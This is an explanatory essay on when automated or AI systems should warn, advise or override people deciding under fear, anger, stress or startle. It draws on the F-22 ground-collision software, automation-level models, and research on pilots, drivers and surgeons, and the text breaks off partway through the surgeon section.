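# When an AI Should Step In on Human Decisions Made Under Emotional Pressure

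## What it means for a machine to step in

People make some of their most serious decisions while afraid, angry, startled or rushed. Software in a cockpit, car, control room or phone can now warn them at such moments, slow them down, or act in their place. When it should do so depends on how strong emotion affects the decision, whether the machine would do any better, and who is entitled to decide.

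In June 2020, a US Air Force pilot was flying an F-22 fighter over Alaska, relying on instruments because of the weather. While focused on a display, the pilot rolled the jet to 135 degrees of bank, partly upside down, and the nose began to fall. At 13,520 feet and about 600 miles per hour, software called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took the controls and flew the aircraft out of its dive. The recovery ended about 2,600 feet above the ground. This account comes from the Air Force Safety Center, as reported in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. According to the same article, another F-22 pilot became disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico in December 2016 and was dropping toward the water at 9,400 feet per minute. This time the software sounded an alert at 1,540 feet, and the pilot recovered the aircraft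 at 1,430 feet.

A machine complements a decision when it informs, warns or advises the person who still makes it, as happened over the Gulf. It overrides a decision when it blocks, changes or replaces that decision, as happened over Alaska. How well a warning works depends on the state of the person who receives it. Auto GCAS has also saved pilots who had fainted under high acceleration and could not have responded to an alert. An override works without any response from the person, but the person then cannot catch the machine's mistake before it takes effect.

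Even here the benefit is debatable, because calling an event a "save" requires a judgment about what the pilot would have done without the software. The Safety Center counts both flights as saves, along with a third F-22 recovery over the Pacific. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts only the Alaskan flight, following guidance from another Defense Department office.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that either pilot was frightened. Spatial disorientation is an illusion in which the inner ear stops registering a slow bank, and a pilot who trusts it has the facts wrong. A frightened or angry person may have the facts right and weigh them either badly or well, which makes it harder to decide when a machine should step in.

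### Emotion, stress, startle and their neighbours

*Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, defines an emotion as a coordinated reaction to an event that bears on survival. Thoughts, body, face and feelings change together, and the person leans toward acting, for example by approaching or withdrawing. A mood is more diffuse and can persist without a particular trigger. Integral emotion arises from the decision itself, as when an investor fears losing money on a risky fund. Incidental emotion comes from something else, as when the same investor is nervous about giving a speech. It is irrelevant to the choice but often sways it, usually without the person noticing.

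Acute stress is the short-lived bodily and mental response to a threat or demand, lasting from minutes to about an hour. The systematic review *Do stress hormones influence choice?* adds to the usual definition that the threat or demand must exceed what the person feels able to cope with. Catecholamines, the hormones that include adrenaline, surge at once. Cortisol rises more slowly, and some of its effects typically appear only about an hour after the stress began.

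Startle is a fast, involuntary reaction to a sudden event. Rivera, Talone and colleagues collected laboratory timings of it in *Startle and Surprise on the Flight Deck*. The reflex begins within a tenth of a second of a bang or flash and ends within about a second and a half. It can impair simple movements for up to three seconds, continuous steering for up to ten, and mental arithmetic for thirty seconds to a minute. Surprise, by contrast, is a mismatch between what a person expected and what they perceive. It can happen without a loud noise, for example when an expected signal fails to come.

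*Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* defines workload as the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform, caused by lost sleep, long hours awake, the time of day or the work itself. According to the review *Fatigue in Aviation*, heavy work can demand more effort than a tired person can give, while very light work can reveal sleepiness that was hidden.

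An emergency may bring on several of these states together, but they call for different remedies, and designing for "stress" in general would miss those differences. Nobody can suppress the startle reflex, but it passes, so a machine might only need to hold things steady for a minute. A surprised person needs an explanation, an overloaded person needs fewer tasks, and a tired person needs rest. Another alarm may make overload worse. Delay sometimes works for anger. Lerner and colleagues cite an experiment in which provoked anger changed people's decisions immediately but not after ten minutes, though they allow that such cases may be rare. Pointing out the source of a mood can help when the mood is unrelated to the decision. When researchers reminded people of the day's weather, it stopped affecting how they judged their lives.

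People who write accident and incident reports often confuse startle with surprise. Rivera and colleagues searched two decades of voluntary reports by US airline and commuter crews and found 134 in which "startle" described the crew's own reaction. Only 49 of these involved an event intense enough to startle someone. In the other 85, or 63%, the pilots probably meant surprise. However, only one reader coded each report, and the count depends on a strict definition of startle that requires intensity. European aviation rules, quoted in Masson's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* (2026), define startle as the first involuntary reaction to "an unexpected event" and don't mention intensity, so some of the 85 might count as startle under that definition.

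Researchers are not much more careful with these terms. In *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle and surprise*, Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) found that writers on aviation use "stress", "startle" and "surprise" interchangeably, and pointed out that one published definition of surprise could pass for another author's definition of stress. In the international ergonomics standard set out in *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, "mental stress" means the external load on a person and "strain" means its effect on them, so a psychologist and an ergonomist could agree that an operator was under stress and mean different things.

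Some direct evidence suggests that startle and surprise are worth separating. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) put 26 professional pilots through eight flights in a moving simulator, with events such as a lightning strike, a false stall warning and a heavy load breaking loose. While flying, the pilots heard a number every two and a half seconds and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Pilots answered more slowly the more startled they reported being, but surprise had no significant link with speed.

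That seems to clash with Masson, who writes that surprise alone matters more in operations than startle does, and that it worsened the outcome in over 70% of the accidents that a European research project reviewed. It also seems inconsistent with the incident reports, in which none of the 49 genuine startles ended badly. But the clicking task measured speed over 28 seconds, not whether the pilot understood what was wrong with the aircraft, and surprise should mainly impair that understanding. A reasonable reading is that startle delays a pilot by seconds while surprise can make the pilot lose track of what is happening, so a machine that treats them alike will be wrong about one of them.

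### Four stages, each with its own level

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system doing independently what a person used to do. That makes automation sound all-or-nothing. An older scale by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had ten levels, each giving the machine more control and the person less.

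The now standard model comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The level of automation is how much of a decision the machine carries out, from offering information to acting without asking. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four levels of automation instead of one.

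Over the Gulf of Mexico, Auto GCAS gathered and analysed the information (height, attitude, rate of descent), then left the pilot to choose what to do and do it. Over Alaska, it also chose the action and carried it out. A machine complements a person when it automates much of the gathering and analysis but leaves the choice to them, and overrides them when it takes over the choice, the action or both. Complementary systems differ in how much they leave the person to deliberate about. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool used in the control room of an electricity grid. It gives operators the evidence for and against a range of possible actions, and is designed not to give a recommendation that they could only accept or reject. A collision alarm also complements the pilot, but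 leaves little to deliberate about.

The stages also help identify which part of a decision emotion has impaired. The disoriented pilot failed at gathering and analysing information, so an alert could correct the error. An enraged driver may see the road clearly but fail at choosing what to do, and more information about the road will not obviously help.

Parasuraman and colleagues insisted that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. They judge a design first by its effects on the person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models like Parasuraman's may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match what happens in practice.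 The four stages are a good vocabulary for describing what a machine does, but finding out how it affects operators requires trials in the setting where they work.

### Three views of what emotion is worth

Arguments about intervention return again and again to three positions.

One view is that emotion is noise that machines should remove. A feeling left over from an unrelated quarrel has no bearing on the choice at hand, yet people are poor at shutting it out. Lerner and colleagues report that such incidental emotion sways choices even when real money is at stake. In one experiment, disgust led people to get rid of their possessions even though the experimenters had warned them of this effect. Integral emotion, which arises from the choice itself, can also mislead, as when someone afraid of flying drives instead and takes a greater risk of death. If effort and warnings fail, the remedy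 has to come from outside the person. Lerner and colleagues put their hopes in well-chosen defaults and, as a more forceful measure, compulsory delays such as the waiting period before a gun purchase. Intervention by a machine would take this approach further.

Opponents argue that emotion carries information that machines lack. The best evidence that emotion carries information comes from patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that joins feeling to thought. In gambling experiments, these patients keep choosing options they understand are bad, even to the point of bankruptcy, apparently because they do not feel the fear that would stop other people. Volz and Hertwig (2016) conclude that emotions are neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and that how reasonable their influence is depends on how well they fit the environment. The experiments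 do not show that machines lack this information. That would take evidence that, for example, a nurse's unease responds to something no sensor records, or that the feeling is part of what the person wants and so part of what a good decision must serve.

Others hold that a person must keep final authority, regardless of how emotion affects their judgement. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) defend a version of this view for robots and other AI in power, water and transport networks. They accept that stress and overload degrade human judgement in a crisis. But they would still leave high-consequence and strategic decisions to people, because AI may fail when events don't fit the assumptions behind its training, and people are better at reading context and weighing values. They make an exception for tasks that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing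 an electricity grid within milliseconds.

This last position concerns who should have authority, not who decides more accurately, so proof that the machine decides better does not refute it. The position also does not rule out every override. In the F-22, for example, the software enforces a minimum altitude that the pilot sets. It is debatable whether setting a limit beforehand counts as keeping the last word.

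### The designer's questions

Someone who has to build or judge such a system needs to answer a series of questions, not just pick a view. The order of the questions matters because a "no" to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

Does emotion harm this decision, both in experiments and in real operations? If it does, would the machine decide better with the information it would have at that moment? If so, should it step in with information, a warning, a restraint, or full control? What should trigger it to step in? The trigger could be a feature of the situation, such as altitude, or a sign of the person's state, such as a racing pulse. How sure must the machine be? If it acts on weak evidence, it will make needless interventions, stepping in when the person would have decided well, and if it waits for certainty, it may act too late. Finally, how does the handover of control between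 person and machine work, in either direction, when the person may still be shaken?

A system that passes all of these tests can still lead its users to rely on it badly. Complacency is checking an automated system too little because it has usually worked. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. More broadly, over-reliance means accepting machine output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. All of these issues are harder to handle with chatbots, because a distressed user's decision has no clear limit for software to monitor, such as an aircraft's minimum altitude. The remaining questions are who makes the final decision when person and machine disagree, and who is responsible for the result.

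## Does emotion harm the decision? What experiments show

Researchers can fairly easily show that an emotion changes what people choose, but showing that it makes them choose worse is much harder. Someone might refuse a gamble when frightened and accept it when calm, and either choice might suit them. To call the change harmful, researchers need a standard to judge it by, such as a question with a right answer or an option that loses money over many rounds. Only some experiments on emotion and stress have such a standard, which partly explains why their results seem to conflict.

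### Fear and anger push in opposite directions

Psychologists at first sorted feelings into pleasant and unpleasant, and expected feelings of the same kind to have similar effects. In 1983 Johnson and Tversky had people read newspaper stories and then estimate how many people die from various causes. Readers of grim stories gave higher estimates than readers of cheerful ones, even for causes unrelated to the story. Lerner and colleagues describe this as the first experimental demonstration that a leftover mood can change how people see risk.

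Anger does not fit the scheme because it is unpleasant yet makes people more optimistic. In 2000 Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed the appraisal-tendency framework to explain this. An appraisal is a quick judgement of how certain the outcome of a situation is and who or what controls it. Fear goes with a sense of uncertainty and little control, while anger goes with a sense of certainty and more control. According to the framework, this judgement outlasts the event that caused it and affects how the person judges the next situation. A frightened person then sees an unrelated risk as larger and avoids it, while an angry person sees the same risk as smaller and is more willing to take it.

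Lerner and Keltner first found that habitually fearful people made pessimistic judgements about future events, while habitually angry people made optimistic ones. They then provoked fear or anger in volunteers and found the same difference. The volunteers' sense of certainty and control statistically explained this difference, which supports the proposed mechanism as well as the prediction.

Anger also affects whom people blame. In a 1993 experiment by Keltner and colleagues, people who were angry about something unrelated tended to hold individuals responsible for how life turns out, while sad people attributed more to fate or circumstances. An angry supervisor investigating a problem could therefore blame a colleague when the equipment was at fault. The framework predicts that such tendencies last until the person has dealt with whatever caused the emotion. That could take a long time,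 although in the experiment mentioned earlier the effect of provoked anger had disappeared after ten minutes.

Carry-over depends on the situation and the person. The psychologist Joseph Forgas's model predicts that feelings sway judgement most when a situation is complex and unexpected, as many emergencies are. Yip and Côté found that telling people where their anxiety came from reduced its effect on their risk estimates if they were good at understanding emotions. A message reminding users that they are still upset about something else might therefore help only some of them. Economists have also looked for carry-over in stock markets. Across 26 countries, share prices tended to do better on sunny days, and returns fell after a country's football team was knocked out of the World Cup, but these correlations cannot show what any trader felt.

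The difference between fear and anger matters to a designer because caution helps someone who underrates a danger but hurts someone who overrates it. A machine that always urged caution might steady an angry driver but make a frightened one brake when they shouldn't.

### When people feel too little

Feeling less emotion may make people's decisions worse. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleague Antoine Bechara came close to testing this by studying patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex who gambled until they were bankrupt. Measurements of skin conductance, which rises with sweating, suggested that the patients did this because they lacked the bodily reaction that a high risk normally sets off.

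Damasio calls these reactions somatic markers. In his account, a gut feeling marks an option as good or bad, so the person can pursue or drop it without reasoning through every alternative. A patient who lacks the feeling can still state the odds, but the danger doesn't affect their choice.

In other tasks, however, people with impaired emotion do better. *Emotions and decisions* (Volz and Hertwig, 2016) discusses an experiment by Shiv and colleagues in which players repeatedly chose between keeping a dollar and investing it. An investment had an even chance of losing the dollar or gaining $2.50, so investing was more profitable on average than keeping the dollar. Patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion earned more than players with intact emotions, apparently because possible losses bothered them less.

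Fear of loss steers people away from risky options in both tasks. This protected people in Damasio and Bechara's task, where the risky option was ruinous, but cost them money in Shiv's, where it was profitable. The difference illustrates Volz and Hertwig's point about fit with the environment. So nobody can tell whether a user's fear is helpful or harmful without knowing how the risks in that setting usually turn out.

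Whether emotion harms a decision again depends on the standard used to judge it. In another of their examples, healthy people preferred Pepsi to Coke in a blind tasting but switched to Coke once they knew the brands. Patients with ventromedial damage chose Pepsi both times. Some economists would count the patients' consistency as more rational, but enjoying a familiar brand is not obviously a mistake.

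Volz and Hertwig also question how researchers decide that emotion was at work. People choose differently when an offer is described as "keeping" $20 of $50 than when it is described as "losing" $30, although the outcome is the same. De Martino and colleagues found in 2006 that this effect was associated with activity in the amygdala, a brain structure that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and they concluded that emotion played a key role. That conclusion follows only if the amygdala is active exclusively during emotional processing, which nobody has established. Experiments that change people's emotions, like Lerner and Keltner's, are better evidence.

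### What stress does to thinking

Many researchers who study acute stress begin with the mental abilities that decisions rely on. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants to examine three of these abilities: working memory (holding information in mind and updating it), cognitive flexibility (switching between rules) and inhibition (suppressing an impulse or ignoring a distraction). Effects were measured in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between stressed and unstressed people in standard deviations.

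Stress impaired working memory by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.33). If scores follow a bell curve, the average stressed participant did about as well as someone at the 42nd percentile of the unstressed group. The impairment was 0.30 when the task put a heavy load on memory and close to zero when it did not. Cognitive flexibility also fell by 0.30, but this estimate comes from only six studies with 280 people, and its interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58.

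Inhibition showed no significant change overall. When Shields and colleagues divided the tasks into two types, stress made people better at holding back a primed action (by 0.30) and worse at shutting out distracting information (by 0.21). Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary that reuses the original title, objects that Shields and colleagues misclassified many of the tasks. For example, repeating back a short list seems to test working memory more than inhibition. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defends the grouping as based on earlier research. Because the improvement in self-restraint depends on this disputed grouping and has a wide interval, a designer should not count on stressed users to hold back.

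More severe stressors impaired working memory more, and the impairment grew as time passed after the stress began. Surprisingly, the size of the cortisol rise did not predict the size of the impairment, so a machine that infers a person's ability to think from bodily signs of stress may misjudge it.

The harm to working memory may explain a change in how deeply people think. *Acute Stress and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used a choice task in which each strategy required a known amount of working memory. Stress impaired the sophisticated strategies that depend on working memory but not the simpler ones. This harms a decision only when a simple strategy gives the wrong answer. A pilot or surgeon who has drilled a response may need little working memory to carry it out, so results from volunteers facing an unfamiliar task might not apply to them.

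### What stress does to choices about money

People whose working memory is weakened can compensate by paying closer attention or choosing a simpler method, so researchers have tested decisions directly, usually with gambles. Starcke and Brand's 2016 meta-analysis covered 32 studies of decisions after laboratory stress. According to the summary in *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, stress had significant effects only where seeking rewards and taking risks is a disadvantage. Starcke and Brand suggest that stress may alter the release of dopamine and so draw people towards large, immediate rewards, or that it may weaken executive control so that they choose without considering all the options.

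Experiments have found conflicting effects of stress on decisions. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, participants chose a guaranteed win over one with a 10%, 25% or 50% chance more often after stress. The authors suggest that the safe option took less effort to evaluate. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists studies in which stress made men take more risks and women fewer, others in which it made men more cautious, and others that found no difference between the sexes. In a gambling task reported in *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?*, stressed people were worse at matching the size of their bets to the odds, but stress had no significant effect on the other measures, so this one result could be due to chance.

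Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, attribute part of this confusion to the crude measure used in most earlier studies, which was how often people gambled. A person may gamble less because they dislike risk, because losses weigh on them more than gains, or because their choices have become erratic. To separate these causes, the researchers had 120 people choose between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, 150 times on each of two days. Before choosing, each person held an arm in either ice-cold or lukewarm water for three minutes, and the cold water raised cortisol.

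The researchers then fitted a model in which a gain of x dollars has a subjective value of x^ρ and a loss of x dollars has a value of −λx^ρ, each multiplied by its probability. When ρ is below 1, the person avoids risk when choosing between gains, and when λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size. A third number, μ, measures how consistently the person picks the option that the model values more highly. The ice-water stress barely changed the estimates, which were ρ = 0.92, λ = 2.22 and μ = 25.9 without it and 0.92, 2.19 and 25.8 with it. Coming back for a second day had a larger effect, raising λ to 2.57.

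This is strong evidence about simple gambles. In the experiment by Sokol-Hessner and colleagues, participants knew the odds and had nothing to learn, and the risky options were not designed to lose on average. Their result is therefore compatible with Starcke and Brand's finding that stress matters mainly when the tempting choice is a bad one.

Stress is widely believed to make people impatient. Researchers test this by asking participants to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. They often summarise the answers with the formula V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the value today of an amount A that arrives after a delay D. A higher k means more impatience. If k is 1 per month, €40 in a month is worth €20 now.

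*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) combined 11 studies with 1,097 participants. The standardised mean difference was −0.18, where a negative number means more impatience under stress. The 95% interval ran from −0.57 to 0.20, which is too wide to rule out a moderate effect. Without one outlying study, the estimate was −0.03 and the interval narrowed to between −0.17 and 0.11, which leaves room for only a small effect.

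An earlier meta-analysis had reported a moderate-to-large link between stress and impatience, but most of its studies did not induce stress. Many used questionnaires about stress in people's lives, and Forbes and colleagues point out that income and education affect both stress and patience. The results of the 11 experiments varied more than chance would explain. In one of them, stress made people more patient if they generally found life stressful and less patient if they did not. Opposite reactions could cancel out in an average, so stress may have changed some people's choices even though there was no overall effect.

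Stress can also improve decisions. Shields (2016) studied its effect on decision-making competence, the skills behind everyday decisions. Shields and colleagues cite the experiment as a case in which stress enhanced decision-making. This one result does not outweigh the evidence that stress harms working memory, but it is evidence against the view that stress impairs judgement in general.

### Stress against the clock

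Experiments on patience have a weakness as evidence of harm, because nobody can show that a person who wants €20 today is wrong. *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025) reports an experiment in which every problem had a correct answer.

Forty-two people, mostly university students, each took part on two days. On one day they went through the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way to induce stress. They had five minutes to prepare a pitch for their dream job, then had to speak for five minutes without their notes to two "experts" in lab coats who filmed them and never smiled or nodded. Next they counted down aloud from 2,047 in steps of 17 for five minutes, starting again after each mistake. On the other day they talked about their hobbies and counted up in steps of 15, with nobody watching.

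After each session, participants attempted 72 packing problems. The screen showed eight items, each with a weight and a dollar value, and participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether any combination reached a target value without exceeding a weight limit. In one problem, the combination had to be worth at least $158 and weigh no more than 80 kg. Participants could not move or highlight anything on the screen, so they had to keep track of combinations in their heads.

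The researchers measured difficulty as the gap between the target and the highest value possible within the weight limit, divided by the total value of all the items. A small gap makes a problem hard because a slight change in the target would change the answer. Half of the problems were hard and half were easy, and half of each group had a solution.

The main analysis covered the 27 participants whose cortisol clearly rose on the stress day. Larger rises went with slightly lower accuracy, by 1.7 percentage points per standard deviation. This drop did not depend on the difficulty of the problem, although Doroc and colleagues had expected more harm on hard problems. In the full sample, stress was linked to lower accuracy only on hard problems, and only with one of the three measures of stress.

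They then noticed that participants had run out of time on more than a third of the problems. When people answered within the 40 seconds, the same rise in cortisol went with a 0.7-point drop in accuracy, which was not statistically different from zero. When they ran out of time, the drop was 4.5 points. The drop was largest on problems that had a solution, where stress and time pressure together cut accuracy from 83% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing (Doroc, 2026, *Stressed and rushed?*).

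Stress accounts for only part of that fall, because people also did worse on the unstressed day when they ran out of time. Compared with that day, accuracy fell by an extra 18 points on problems with a solution and rose by 7 points on problems without one. Stressed people who ran out of time had become more likely to answer "no", which is wrong when a solution exists and right when it doesn't. If the shift stayed the same size, it would have improved overall accuracy in any set of problems where fewer than about 28% had a solution. This pessimism could lead an emergency planner to miss a workable evacuation route, but it might protect an investor who sees mostly bad offers.

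Eye-tracking pointed to a possible cause. Under stress and time pressure, participants looked at more of the items and seemed to spend less time on each, as if searching widely without settling on a combination. Only the increase in items viewed held up in the more careful statistical models, and the researchers call the evidence tentative. They also found signs that stress most harmed people who scored above the median on the unstressed day. Some of that may be an artefact, because people selected for one good session tend to do less well in another.

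The finding about time pressure was exploratory. The team had not registered its plans in advance and looked for the interaction only after noticing how often people ran out of time. The team also didn't vary the time limit, which was 40 seconds for everyone. People run out of time on problems they find difficult, so being stuck may explain part of the pattern. Stress did not significantly change which of the four types of problem people ran out of time on, but a person can still find some problems of the same type harder than others. A stronger test would randomly assign short and long deadlines. Doroc writes that the team is running follow-up studies.

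The abstract of the 2025 article makes the broader claim that "acute stress impairs the capacity to decide correctly", whereas Doroc later stated that stress alone had little or no effect. Both descriptions fit the data. Across all the problems, higher cortisol was associated with slightly lower accuracy, but nearly all of that loss came from problems where people ran out of time. The abstract's claim also equates cortisol with stress, but in this experiment the rise in cortisol did not correlate significantly with negative mood, pupil size or skin conductance.

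### What a designer may assume

When someone chooses between a few clear options with known odds, a designer should not assume that stress makes the choice worse. Sokol-Hessner's participants had only four seconds to see and answer each question, and stress still made no measurable difference, so a short deadline is not enough to cause harm. The risk is greater when the person has to combine several facts in their head before time runs out. Even then the average loss may be small, and the designer needs to find out which mistakes become more common, because a tendency to say "no" calls for a different response from a tendency to chase rewards.

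How a machine could help depends on the likely cause of the error. If the problem is working memory, the machine could keep the relevant facts on the screen or rule out impossible combinations, and still leave the choice to the person. If the problem is the deadline, it could give the person more time where the situation allows. Neither remedy would help much when an angry person misjudges the risk itself.

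These experiments are probably a poor guide to extreme fear. Ethics limits what researchers can do to volunteers, most participants were young and healthy, and a mock job interview is much less threatening than a fire. Shields and colleagues found that severe stressors did more harm to working memory, which suggests that laboratory results could understate the effect of a real emergency. Training and experience could reduce that effect. Until a designer has evidence from the people and task in question, a sign that the user is stressed is a reason to check the decision, not evidence that it is wrong.

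## Does emotion harm the decision? What accidents, operations and courts show

Studies of pilots, surgeons and judges at work avoid some weaknesses of laboratory experiments, because these people know their jobs and many of their mistakes have real consequences. But outside the laboratory, researchers don't randomly assign people to feel fear or anger. Emotion tends to occur alongside hard cases, short deadlines and heavy workloads, any of which could cause a mistake by itself.

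### Pilots

In *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a NASA report, Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015) examined 12 airline accidents chosen for their variety and identified 212 errors by the crews. The most common error, made 50 times, was failing to understand or assess the situation. Crews also mismanaged competing tasks 36 times, forgot a required action 36 times, and communicated badly 30 times. Only 16 errors were poor decisions or choices of action, and 10 were slips in working the controls.

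So most of the trouble began before anyone chose what to do. Dismukes and colleagues suspect that investigators use "poor decision-making" as a catch-all for failures of attention and memory. In the researchers' account, anxiety makes attention harder to direct and more easily drawn to alarms or threats, while worried thoughts take up working memory. Well-practiced skills suffer less, which would explain why crews rarely mishandled the controls. Airline pilots rehearse the immediate response to an engine fire and usually get it right. Their next steps depend on their location, fuel and the weather, and they cannot rehearse every combination.

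This explanation is plausible, but accident files cannot confirm it because they include only flights that ended badly. Even if nearly every crew in the files was frightened, we can't tell whether fear contributed to the accidents without knowing how many frightened crews landed safely. Stress also coincided with high workload, time pressure and unfamiliar tasks, and Dismukes and colleagues write that their study design could not separate these factors. They add that this hardly matters for their purpose, which is to make crews less prone to error in emergencies. But it matters for designing a machine that responds to fear, because if overload caused the errors, the machine should take over some of the work whether or not the pilots are afraid.

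A simulator can begin to separate these causes. In the odd-or-even clicking task of Chen and colleagues, each extra point on a five-point startle scale slowed the pilots' answers by 49 milliseconds. An engine failure slowed them by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, after the researchers allowed for how startled and surprised each pilot felt. Moving from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would add about 196 milliseconds, so dealing with the failed engine slowed pilots more than the strongest startle the scale could record. The engine failure also cut their accuracy by about 25 percentage points, whereas startle had no significant link with accuracy. More experienced pilots slowed down less. However, the researchers had told the pilots to put flying first, so a late click may sometimes reflect sensible priorities, and the pilots all knew that the danger was simulated.

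Researchers can also keep the task the same and change only whether the pilot expects the event. In a test described by Diarra and colleagues, Casner and colleagues gave 18 pilots a stall, a sudden wind shift near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded more slowly and followed procedures less well when they did not expect the event. The test did not measure bodily reactions, so the cause could be surprise, startle or both.

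A few pilots do much worse than respond slowly. In *Pathological Reactions*, Martin, Murray and Bates (2013) had 18 airline pilots fly an approach in a jet simulator. The cloud was too low for them to see the runway at decision altitude, the height at which pilots must climb away if they can't see it. The researchers startled them 40 feet above that height. Five pilots performed normally, six were slightly slow, and seven did very poorly. Some of the seven climbed away at once, and others reacted after a long delay. Three sank below 100 feet, and two pilots continued to land from badly unstable approaches. Climbing away too early is usually safe, so probably fewer than seven would have been in danger.

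Martin and colleagues also interviewed airline pilots about real emergencies. One recalled a captain who froze during a steep descent. The first officer warned him, tried to take the controls and finally hit him, all without effect. The captain recovered only when an apartment building came into view ahead. In 15 of the 45 events that pilots described, they remembered briefly refusing to believe what was happening. The interviews leave out pilots who died because their denial lasted too long, and accident files leave out those who recovered, so we can't estimate from either source how often such reactions are fatal. But the frozen captain's case shows that a warning can fail completely, even from someone in the next seat.

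### Drivers

Researchers can film drivers and compare crashes with ordinary driving, which accident files don't allow. Tom Dingus and colleagues fitted cameras, sensors and radar to the cars of more than 3,500 American volunteers and recorded each for one to two years. According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database*, drivers who were visibly angry, sad, crying or agitated had nearly ten times the normal crash risk. The estimate comes from 905 crashes that caused injury or damage.

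"Normal" here means model driving by an alert, attentive and sober driver. The tenfold figure therefore compares upset drivers with people driving well, not with the average motorist. It is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of seeing emotion in film of a crash divided by the odds of seeing it in film of ordinary driving. In *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*, Young reanalysed the data on driving errors such as speeding, but not the data on emotion. Removing drivers who had made several errors at once lowered the estimated risk of speeding by about 30%. Removing those who were also doing something else, such as using a phone, raised it again. Young points out that Dingus's team did not match crashes with ordinary driving by time of day or nearness to a junction. Rush-hour junctions produce both collisions and angry drivers, so they may account for some of the tenfold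 figure.

The order of events matters too, because the trouble that ends in a crash may also be what upset the driver. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From emotion to safety-critical events*, studied 193 filmed events in which drivers showed emotion. In 80% of the crashes and 67% of the near-crashes, the emotion came first, then a driving error, then the event. This supports the idea that emotion contributes. But when something in the drive had provoked the anger, drivers were more likely to make the error before showing the anger. Because all the events involved emotion, the study cannot show how often calm drivers make the same errors.

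Visible emotion is rare among drivers. Dingus's team grouped it with alcohol, drugs and drowsiness as impairment, and NEJM Journal Watch reports that all of these together appeared in only 1.92% of ordinary driving segments and were associated with 5.2 times the crash risk. If a factor is present in a share p of ordinary driving and multiplies risk by R, it accounts for roughly p(R − 1)/(1 + p(R − 1)) of crashes. All kinds of impairment combined would therefore account for about 7% of crashes, even if the whole association is causal, and emotion alone would account for less. A car that detected emotion perfectly could still matter a great deal to those few drivers, but it would not prevent most crashes.

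Other studies disagree about whether emotion makes people drive more or less cautiously. In the simulator experiments of *Introducing a multivariate model for predicting driving performance*, very angry drivers went faster and accelerated harder, although highly motivated men drove that way whatever they felt. *Driving Anger, Aberrant Driving Behaviors, and Road Crash Risk* cites two questionnaire studies in which drivers prone to anger had more near misses but no more crashes. *Influences of Emotion on Driving Decisions at Different Risk Levels* found that people in a negative mood related to traffic chose to slow down more often than people in a neutral mood, especially when the risk was high. Lerner and Keltner's theory would predict this if that mood was closer to fear than to anger.

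The best field evidence that emotion itself changes driving comes from *Emotional driving* (2026), a study of traffic around football games. It uses average vehicle speeds, recorded every ten minutes, on major roads around five Florida stadiums between 2015 and 2019. The researchers used the betting odds before each game to measure what fans expected. When bookmakers expected a close game, the winner was nearly a matter of chance, so a home loss disappointed fans much as if the disappointment had been assigned at random. There were 58 such American football games, and the home team lost 34 of them.

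In the hour after those losses, traffic within 3 km of the stadium moved up to 3 miles per hour faster than after close home wins. Average speeds there were only about 22 to 26 miles per hour, and ordinarily differed by less than 1 mile per hour between game days and other days. The effect faded with time and distance. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the results among the games, as expected if the losses caused it.

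Still, nobody measured how any driver felt. Fans may leave early when their team is losing, which would spread out the traffic and let everyone drive faster without being angry. The researchers also compared games by their half-time score, but this only partly checks for that possibility. They found no effect after 308 basketball games, and suggest that crowds were smaller and that dense downtown traffic left less room to speed. *Emotional driving* also cites an earlier study by Wood and colleagues, in which close games were associated with more traffic deaths near the winning team's home. Excitement, as well as frustration, may therefore affect how fans drive.

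### Surgeons

A study of surgeons gives the strongest reason not to treat stress as a fault. *Association Between Surgeon Stress and Major Surgical Complications* (2025) covered 793 operations in which 38 senior surgeons at four university hospitals in Lyon wore chest monitors. The researchers estimated stress from the variation between heartbeats in the first five minutes of each operation. They divided each reading by that surgeon's own median, so a usually tense surgeon counted as stressed only when tenser than usual.

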